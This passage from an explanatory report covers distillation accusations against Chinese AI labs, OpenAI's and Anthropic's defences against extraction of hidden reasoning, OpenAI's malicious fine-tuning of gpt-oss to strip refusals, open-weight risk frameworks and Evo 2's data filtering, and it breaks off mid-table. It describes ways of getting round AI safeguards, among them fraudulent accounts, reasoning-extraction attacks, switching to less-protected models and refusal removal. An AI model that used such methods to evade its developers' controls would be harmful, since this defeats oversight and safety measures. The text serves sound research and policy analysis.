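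Safety transfers imperfectly between models even when the transfer is deliberate. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports a gap in safety between teacher models and the student models that learned from their reasoning. Larger and more capable teachers did not always produce safer students.

Neither experiment covers the case that worries Anthropic and OpenAI most, in which a company trains on a commercial model's everyday answers and then chooses how much safety training to do. The closest evidence comes from tests of finished Chinese models. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of distilling Claude, and in CAISI's tests Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused some kinds of hacking requests but not others. If GLM-5.2 did learn from Claude, then a model trained on another's answers can still have refusals of its own, and their quality depends on its developer.

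### What Anthropic says it found

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using resellers to get round this restriction. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it accused seven companies, including the original three.

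| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
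| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | |
| SenseTime | not accused | no figure | |

The February campaigns focused on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader and had it write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid censored topics. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If that is right, a rival can begin learning from a new model almost as soon as it is released.

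Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges in the September column. Anthropic had earlier put Alibaba's campaign at 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. That is about 4.8 million a week, compared with roughly 11.5 million a week in the September count. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have found more of it.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the answers to help train three generations of its Qwen models. It also had Claude help build its training systems and research new model designs. A company can get that second kind of help through ordinary use of an AI assistant, without training on the model's answers.

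Some companies collected Claude's answers to questions other people had written. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

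The counts are a poor guide to how much each company gained. Stanford needed only 52,000 examples for Alpaca, and DeepSeek used about 800,000 to distill R1 into its smaller models. Alibaba's total is nearly 190 times as large as DeepSeek's set, but it may include failed attempts, repeated questions and a lot of ordinary engineering work. Even 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could be useful for training a student model.

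Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the companies with "high confidence". Its evidence includes network addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same users. Outsiders cannot check most of this because the records are private.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI told the US Congress in February that DeepSeek seemed to be trying to distill American models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access those models.

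OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, is more detailed. Since o1, OpenAI has shown customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. From the first week of July, it saw attempts to obtain the full reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked related activity to a group of more than 15,000 users and said it had stopped all of it by 28 July.

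OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but was not sure everyone involved was working together. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that the 16,000 requests were attempts and that OpenAI did not say how many succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

### OpenAI's test of what hidden reasoning adds

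A model's full reasoning can include false starts, checks and intermediate steps that don't appear in the final answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes an experiment on how much more a rival's model would learn from this reasoning than from the final answer alone.

The teacher was a model in the class of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. It worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then made two students from the same pretrained model. One trained on what a customer would see: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of software tools. The other trained on the same material, but with the exact reasoning instead of the summaries.

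OpenAI fine-tuned both students, then gave them a small amount of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. After each stage, it tested them on two measures of cyber ability. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as web browsers. The scores below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). They are for students allowed to write up to the test's limit of about 520,000 tokens.

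| Test and stage | Student with summaries | Student with exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench after fine-tuning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench after reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro after fine-tuning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro after reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

After fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better than the one trained on summaries. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish report, says that after reinforcement learning this student stayed ahead only with the largest token allowance and fell behind with smaller ones. With about 16,000 tokens, it scored 13.6% on ExploitBench, while the student trained on summaries scored 18.0%. It may have learned to reason at length and run out of tokens.

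OpenAI concluded that protecting its models' reasoning can limit how much cyber ability passes to a student. The scores at the largest allowance support this, and a determined attacker might well pay for runs that long. But after a little reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries also rose from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro, more than double what the student trained on exact reasoning had scored without reinforcement learning. A rival that is good at reinforcement learning may therefore lose less when a company hides its model's reasoning.

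Both students learned from OpenAI's teacher, so comparing them measures only what the exact reasoning added, not the full effect of distillation. Real rivals start from other models, use other training methods and probably collect incomplete or faulty records. OpenAI plans to repeat the test with different students and training procedures. Even a clear result would show only what a rival could gain, not whether Moonshot or DeepSeek had gained it.

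### Denials and doubts

Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware, which also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI's accusation in September does not directly contradict the denial, because it concerned people associated with Moonshot and did not establish what the company had trained. The requests that OpenAI saw in late July probably came too late to shape Kimi K3, which was released that month, but Anthropic's figures for Moonshot start earlier.

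Outside researchers have looked for traces of distillation in models' reasoning. A group from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and two other organisations gave several open-weight models 90 questions, along with the opening words of a closed model's reasoning, and compared their continuations with the closed model's own. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, Kimi K3's continuations were strikingly similar to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some questions. A DeepSeek model and one from the American company Thinking Machines did not resemble Claude in this way.

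The researchers said their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Two models can resemble each other because they learned from the same web pages, which may include answers from Claude or GPT that other people posted. The lack of resemblance doesn't rule out distillation by DeepSeek either, since a model trained before July could not have learned from the exchanges Anthropic counted that month.

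China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations on 9 September. It said they had no basis in fact or law and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended distillation as an important principle of open-source development and warned that restricting it would disadvantage the United States. Meta has released open-weight models, so it has an interest in other developers being free to build on existing models.

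The accusers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have commercial interests too, since they lose customers if a rival can offer similar abilities more cheaply. The measures they favour would also hold back careful competitors. Rules that OpenAI introduced on 20 November ban customers from using its models or their outputs to build a substitute for them, whether by writing training data, grading answers or selecting examples. According to 日本時事新聞, the ban depends on what the customer is building, not on how well they test it.

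A commercial motive does not make the evidence false, and the fraudulent accounts are serious even if distillation itself is legitimate. The claim about distillation's effects is weaker. Anthropic said in February that rapid progress at the Chinese laboratories depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. DeepSeek's published work on reinforcement learning shows that at least some of the progress was its own, and nobody has publicly measured the share that came from distillation.

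### Bans and identity checks

A single request rarely shows that the sender is distilling a model. A question about data analysis might come from a student, a bank or a rival laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every common method of distillation also has legitimate uses. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar requests that all target one narrow skill.

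Once a company finds a network of accounts, it can ban them all. OpenAI's weekly actions against suspected campaigns have affected thousands to tens of thousands of accounts, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the pace rose sharply over the summer. These figures measure OpenAI's effort rather than how much distillation it prevents. When Anthropic banned the accounts it had found by February, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. Alibaba later lost a group of nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly moved its traffic to another group.

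Anthropic now asks some users to prove their identity when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail. This should make fraudulent accounts more expensive to create, but it doesn't let Anthropic track where Claude's answers go afterwards. SenseTime's vendors recorded people's conversations with Claude on other companies' services. Anthropic also says MiniMax set up a reselling business through a shell company to collect such conversations. Honest users whose location or habits trigger a check have to hand over documents or lose access.

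OpenAI has also begun requiring resellers that connect customers directly to its models to apply for approval. A company that only builds a GPT model into its own app does not need approval.

### Protecting the reasoning

Outside researchers have recovered reasoning that developers meant to hide, and Anthropic says several rival laboratories have too. The developers have since improved their protection of this reasoning.

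OpenAI measured the improvement by using six AI models as attackers. They had only the information available to an outside user and adapted to the target's responses. Their average success rate in recovering reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. For reasoning from the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

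If an attacker made 16,000 attempts, a 54% success rate would produce 8,640 pieces of reasoning and a 0.2% rate would produce 32. But real attackers can drop methods that fail. Anthropic says one laboratory tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different approach, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. The average success rate can therefore be low even when one method works reliably. OpenAI advises other developers to record successful attacks and repeat them whenever the defences change. OpenAI measured these success rates itself, and the model changed along with the protections, so the figures do not show how much the protections alone achieved.

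Anthropic introduced new filters in October and said they had cut the amount of reasoning taken through its systems by between 90% and more than 99%. It said the filters wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, which could still mean almost 50,000 a day on a service with 50 million legitimate daily requests. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic charges for blocked requests and has asked some developers to change how their software works, both of which the company itself listed as drawbacks. OpenAI's November account did not include a rate of wrongly blocked requests.

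OpenAI's changes also affect honest developers. Some programs shorten or edit earlier parts of a conversation to save money. With the newest models, this can make the system discard the reasoning that came after the edited part, so the model has to reason again. The customer may then pay more, wait longer and get a worse answer. OpenAI provides a tool that shortens conversations without causing this problem, but developers have to adopt it.

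Hiding the reasoning doesn't stop rivals from training on a teacher model's final answers or the grades it gives, both of which customers pay for. Anthropic said in February that it was working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. This is difficult because a clear and complete answer is useful both to customers and for training.

### Shared warnings and government action

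One company's defences can push a rival towards another company's models. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to learn cyber skills from Fable, its most capable generally available model, and gave up after Fable's safeguards hindered the attempt. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protections. They mainly used Opus 4.6 to grade the other model's answers.

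Zhipu was preparing its GLM-5.3 model at the time. 日本時事新聞 reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute later found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at producing attack code. The timing is suggestive, but Zhipu could have achieved some or all of that improvement through its own training.

Because distillers move between providers, warnings are more useful when companies share them. OpenAI gave its September findings to the Frontier Model Forum and government channels, and Anthropic passes technical details to other laboratories and cloud companies. Shared information has helped Anthropic confirm who was behind some of the February campaigns. It helps less if one provider leaves an older model poorly protected, or if a cloud company offers the same model with fewer checks. OpenAI said in September that it still had to bring the versions of its models that partners host up to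 the standard of its own service.

The American government has taken the companies' side. In a White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused China of systematically extracting American models' capabilities, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning that named six Chinese companies. The agencies advised developers to improve detection, share intelligence and alter a model's responses when they suspect malicious distillation. A wrongly suspected customer might then get worse answers without knowing why.

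OpenAI wants a law that would let the government identify and sanction foreign organisations that extract capabilities by training on a model's answers. Sanctions might deter a company that sells abroad, but they cannot remove what a student model has already learned, and they would have little effect on anyone who had downloaded that model's weights.

OpenAI and Anthropic also support tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. Anthropic argues that distillation weakens the existing controls by giving Chinese laboratories another way to catch up, but that distilling at scale still takes advanced chips. Both points can be true. A student model needs computing power for training, and more for reinforcement learning, so a chip shortage would slow distillation. But distillation also lets a laboratory do more with the chips it has, and the laboratory gains most from a teacher model's answers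 when it lacks the resources to discover the same methods itself.

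## gpt-oss: how OpenAI estimated the harm of releasing weights

OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models private and hides their reasoning from rivals. But on 5 August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models that show their full reasoning and have almost no restrictions on use. OpenAI could not withdraw the models once they were released, so it first tried to measure how much damage a capable attacker could do with the larger one. Its study is an example of how a developer can estimate uplift before a release.

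### Attacking the model before anyone else could

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the version they released refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that a determined attacker will modify the model, and can fine-tune it to stop refusing or to become better at a harmful task. The researchers therefore did both themselves, which they call malicious fine-tuning, and tested the result.

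OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company wanted to answer. The first, which sets an absolute limit, was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model has High capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The second question, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

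Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, a way to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not have trained a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI staff acted as the attacker, using the company's best reinforcement learning methods, which few real attackers could match.

OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained one version on biology and web browsing and another on computer-hacking exercises. OpenAI's rules also cover AI that speeds up AI research, but the researchers did not train a version for this because gpt-oss was far from the limit in those rules.

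A paper on making a model more dangerous could help attackers. OpenAI published only a general description of the training and kept the altered weights private.

### Biology: good answers, weak troubleshooting

The study compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. It also included a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High capability.

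| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss vs experts | vs o3 | vs open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | about 20% | Higher | Lower | About the same |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Lower | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly higher than R1-0528 |
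| Errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

The unmodified gpt-oss scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer them, but after fine-tuning it beat the experts. A developer that tested only the unmodified version would have concluded that the model was no help. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed, even though OpenAI had given it extra training.

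The expert scores are hard to compare because they were not all calculated the same way. The 80% combines the experts' most common answers, whereas the 36.4% is the score of one expert who did better than about four-fifths of the others. An expert at that level scored 63% on the hands-on knowledge test, and OpenAI reports that every model it tested scored higher. Whether a model appears to be above or below expert level can therefore depend on which human score is used.

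The biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five percentage points better than R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include.

### Cybersecurity: little gain from fine-tuning

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately insecure program to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Training raised the model's score on these by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's.

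OpenAI also tested the model on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to carry out a whole operation. No model completed any of these operations without help. The study reports some success with hints, but the model card reports none. The two documents used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, so small differences between their scores mean little.

Fine-tuning helped more in biology than in hacking because much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking exercises, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4% of attempts. Most of its failures were general mistakes, such as misjudging how long a command would take or giving up on a promising approach.

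An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect of repeated attempts with this formula:

*chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)*

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* is lower when the model tends to repeat the same mistakes. If *p* is 10% and the model makes 12 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 72% when the attempts are independent (*α* = 1) and 31% when *α* is 0.5.

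The researchers estimated from the model's actual scores that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own computers could pay for that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention long before then.

### The decision and the outside reviewers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either subject. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but would not significantly advance it. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

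Before the release, OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on laboratory procedures and a new troubleshooting test whose questions were not online.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. It was most concerned about how OpenAI decided what counted as High. The closed model o3 had already beaten experts on three of the four biology tests, so the fourth, ProtocolQA, was especially important. One reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA because it is an imperfect test of real troubleshooting, but OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests missed.

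When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgement and had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, which it did not share. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to those thresholds, though they can see that it did worse than experts on some tests.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change.

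### Marginal risk, step by step

A marginal-risk analysis starts with a specific threat. The analyst then lists the tools an attacker already has and the defences already in place, measures what the new model adds, and states how uncertain the answer is. The table applies these steps to OpenAI's work on biology.

| Step | What OpenAI did | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threat | Imagined a skilled attacker who fine-tunes the model, and set a limit based on help to novices | How a novice would get the altered model |
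| List existing tools | Tested three open-weight models and o3 | What a novice could do with only a search engine |
| List existing defences | Did not measure them | Whether checks on DNA orders, for example, would stop an attack |
| Measure the addition | Found a gain of three to five points over R1-0528 and almost none over o3 in SecureBio's tests | Whether a few points matter in a real laboratory |
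| State the uncertainty | Reported margins of several points on some tests | How far the tests as a whole might be wrong |

The result depends heavily on which model the attacker would otherwise use. An attacker limited to R1-0528 would gain a few points from gpt-oss, while one who could trick o3 into answering would gain almost nothing on average, though OpenAI might notice the o3 use and close the account.

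A person with only a search engine might gain far more. Zhang describes a March 2026 experiment by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities in which novices answered biosecurity questions. Those with access to leading AI models were about four times as accurate as those with internet search alone. Open-weight models can therefore be similar in ability and still help novices a lot. Answering questions accurately is much easier than making a weapon, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how much the models would help someone make one.

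OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open-weight models that it had not fine-tuned, which probably made the release look more harmful than it was. When OpenAI tested the unmodified gpt-oss without browsing, another open-weight model scored at or near its level on most tests. However, the fine-tuned model was generally the most capable of the open-weight group, and its lead on TroubleshootingBench was too large to be explained by chance.

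Models with similar scores can also differ in how much they cost to run. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, notes that Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, while the larger gpt-oss has about 117 billion and fits on a single high-end chip. He thought one of the biology results might be a substantial jump, but he was unsure how much the lower cost would matter to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge they did not count ease of use in their estimate.

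The estimate changed while OpenAI was working on it. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. Alibaba and Moonshot then released models that OpenAI found to be competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. Releasing the same weights a few months earlier would have had a larger marginal effect.

### How small steps add up

If every developer compares its model with the latest one available, the standard moves with each release. Suppose that a score of 80 on some test means a model is dangerous, and that three companies each release a model if it scores no more than three points above the best open-weight model. The scores below are invented.

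| Release | Company | Score | Points above the previous release | Points above the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 62 | | |
| 1 | A | 65 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | B | 68 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | C | 70 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | A | 73 | 3 | 11 |
| 5 | B | 76 | 3 | 14 |
| 6 | C | 78 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 | A | 81 | 3 | 19 |

Each company can truthfully claim that it added very little, but with a release every two months, open-weight models would still go from well below the danger level to above it in 14 months.

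Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and recommend considering absolute risk as well. An absolute limit of 80 would have stopped the seventh release. But the limit has to be set at the right level, and tests have to measure a model's ability accurately. If fine-tuning could add four points the developer missed, the sixth release would already be over the limit. Danger may also rise gradually, in which case the first six releases did some harm too.

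Comparing every model with those available a year earlier would make the total increase easier to see, but it would not show how much one company's decision had changed. If company A had withheld its second model, release 4, people could still have downloaded release 3, which scored 70. Release 4 scored 11 points above the starting level, but A's decision to release it added only three of those points.

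thezvi thought OpenAI had taken one of these small steps. It had made a smaller, cheaper and more effective model and released it because the improvement was not large enough to worry about, and other companies could then do the same. Even so, he considered OpenAI's combination of an absolute and a relative limit the right rule for a company that had decided to release weights, provided that a different result would have stopped it.

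### Whether to count what others will publish

Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose a rule for the whole field is meant for situations like this. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and each reasons that its own release will do no harm because the other is about to publish anyway. If both release their models, both predictions come true, partly because the companies acted on them. If each company instead asked what it wanted every company to do, both might hold back.

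One reply is that withholding something already available protects nobody and deprives people of its benefits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected those benefits to be much larger than the harms, and mentioned privacy, new research and gpt-oss-120b's ability to answer difficult health questions. thezvi accepts a version of this reply, arguing that once another company has made the situation dangerous, matching it does not make things much worse, and that a rule against any improvement would work only if other developers followed it too.

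The reply is strong when the other model is already public. By August 2025 nobody could withdraw Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking, so keeping gpt-oss private would not have removed the abilities it shared with them. The reply is much weaker when a company only predicts that a rival will publish, since the prediction may be wrong and the release may influence what the rival does. Even when a rival's model is public, a new model adds something if it is cheaper, easier to run or better at one important task.

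A company can measure marginal risk against models that people can already download, ignoring releases it only expects, and also support a shared absolute limit. Keeping to that limit when others do not would sometimes mean giving up the benefits of a release without preventing the harm, so the limit is easier to defend when several developers adopt it.

Not everyone who wanted caution opposed the release. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose views thezvi reports, was mostly satisfied with OpenAI's biology tests. He saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge gpt-oss to have been High risk, but thought the release would make the world safer overall.

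thezvi worried more about help to other developers. The models' full reasoning is good training material, and he expected Chinese companies to distill gpt-oss, build on it and work out parts of OpenAI's training method. OpenAI's study looked for malicious users, so it could not measure this kind of uplift. A company might learn a great deal from gpt-oss without wanting to hurt anyone, and then release a stronger model with less testing.

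### Two subjects at one date

A study of biology and cybersecurity also leaves out many other harms, such as the sexual deepfakes that followed the release of Stable Diffusion. Wallace and colleagues say that gpt-oss may have unintended effects in areas they did not measure.

OpenAI may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve in biology and cybersecurity. The training data for its tests was fairly small and included no examples of unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI gave the model simple tools, although other researchers have had better results by dividing a task among several AI agents. An attacker might also train the model on some of the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

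OpenAI tried several other methods for cybersecurity, and none improved the results by more than four percentage points. That is good evidence about the methods of 2025, but the weights will remain available as methods improve. Many of the model's hacking failures were due to poor planning and clumsy use of tools, and better software around the model might correct some of them without new training.

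Attackers may also have more resources than OpenAI assumed. METR gives the example of a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The company intends no harm, and OpenAI treated this case as outside its study.

More testing may not settle the matter. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can restrict a closed model if new evidence appears, whereas OpenAI had to decide whether the risk was acceptable before it released the gpt-oss weights.

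### Lower limits for open weights

The framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in 2026 recommends stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones. Tse and colleagues base these limits on four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the developer considers | Why open weights change it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model and who oversees it | Anyone can run it anywhere, without the developer's controls |
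| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model makes possible | A skilled team can increase its abilities by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well society can prevent harm or recover from it | Defenders can use the model too |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company considers a closed model dangerous at a score of 80. If fine-tuning could add ten points to an open-weight model, the company would have to treat a score of 70 before release as equally dangerous. It might set the limit lower still, because more people could misuse the model and nobody could cut off their access. The framework gives no formula, so developers have to judge whether the first three dimensions together create more risk than society can absorb.

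The same model could therefore be acceptable in a well-prepared society and too dangerous in a less prepared one. People in both can download released weights, so a cautious developer would presumably have to pay most attention to the places with the weakest defences.

After assessing a model, a developer puts it in one of three zones. It can release a green model fully, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and must suspend the release of a red one. Z.ai, for example, staged the release of GLM-5.3, citing the model's potential for misuse. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release lets a company stop if it finds a problem, but only until the weights are public.

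Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much testing a model needs. A model that exceeds the best closed ones should get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only lighter checks. This could bring back the problem of small steps, because as closed models improve, a model with the same dangerous abilities will fall further behind them and qualify for less testing. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this with fixed red lines and by asking developers to review periodically whether several small increases have added up.

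Z.ai helped write the rules it would use to judge its own releases, and nothing forces it to follow them. Two developers could also apply the framework to the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Still, developers who follow it would test what a model can do after people modify it, and few open-weight developers have reported such tests.

### Describing the attacker in advance

The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups. The last two can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy, which an ordinary user can then download. Testing only what ordinary users can do by themselves will miss this risk.

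Zhang's 2026 proposal would have developers describe likely attackers before testing a model, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. The description would cover the six attributes of an actor's capacity that Zhang identifies. OpenAI's account of its imagined attacker covers most of them:

| Attribute | OpenAI's imagined attacker |
|---|---|
| Technical skill | Can do advanced further training, but cannot build a similar model from scratch |
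| Knowledge of the subject | Can collect specialist data |
| Organisation | Not stated |
| Infrastructure | Has strong reinforcement learning software |
| Money | Can spend millions of dollars on computing |
| Time | Not stated |

The missing details affect the result. In the hacking tests, OpenAI usually counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. That may be realistic for a criminal with little time, but a large team with a year could make hundreds of attempts. A written profile of the attacker would let outsiders check whether the test allowed a realistic number of attempts. It would also make it harder for a developer to choose a weaker attacker after seeing the scores.

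Zhang examined the safety policies of 12 developers and found few complete descriptions of attackers. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe an attacker for either cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The start-up Magic was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Most of the detailed policies came from companies that keep the weights of their leading models private. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which release theirs, had published little of this kind.

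Meta's policy, revised in April 2026, is more detailed and refers to both small groups of low or moderate skill and well-resourced groups of highly skilled people. Meta aims to test against competent, motivated attackers and to account for their money, computing power and access to laboratories. This could justify releasing a model that only a large, expert group could turn into a weapon. But terms such as "moderate skill" are open to interpretation, and a developer releasing weights openly needs a convincing reason to believe that a large, expert group would not do the difficult work and share the result.

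## Evo 2 and filtered language models: leaving dangerous data out before release

A developer that wants to release a model's weights can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of them by removing documents and other data on a dangerous subject before training. Researchers call this data filtering. If it works, the model gives little help with that subject, even to someone who has removed its refusals.

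After refusal training, a model's weights still contain what it learned earlier, which is why people could cheaply remove Llama 2's refusals and keep its abilities. Researchers have also tried to erase knowledge from finished models, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each on one batch of examples, usually bring it back. To misuse a filtered model, an attacker has to teach it the missing subject, which takes suitable data, skill and computing power. Whether filtering is worthwhile depends largely on how much of each the attacker needs.

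### The viruses missing from Evo 2

In February 2025, the Arc Institute, an American biology research organisation, released Evo 2, a model that predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence much as GPT-2 predicts the next word in a text. Training on this task teaches it which sequences are plausible in nature, so it can help estimate, for example, whether a mutation in a human gene is likely to cause disease. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the training data contained over 9.3 trillion letters and included more than 128,000 whole genomes. The institute released the weights, the code and the data.

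Someone might use a genome model like Evo 2 to design or alter viruses that infect people. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they therefore left all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. They kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria.

They then tested Evo 2 on the excluded viruses. It was bad at predicting their DNA, and its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses had no correlation with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins worked. Its scores for bacterial and human proteins were about as good as those of leading protein models. When the researchers tried to make it write proteins from dangerous human viruses, the results were effectively random. They warned that further training might get round the exclusion.

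### Training Evo 2 on the missing viruses

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested that warning on a seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. They fine-tuned one copy on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses and held back 12 others for testing. They fine-tuned a second copy on bacteriophage genomes to see how much any further training would change the results.

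They measured the outcome by perplexity:

*perplexity = e^(average error per letter)*

The error is again −ln(probability the model gave to the correct letter). DNA has four letters, so a model that gave each a 25% probability would have an average error of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. A perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

| Version of Evo 2 | Median perplexity on the 110 viruses | Median perplexity on the 12 held back |
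|---|---|---|
| As released, with a shorter input limit | 3.84 | 3.83 |
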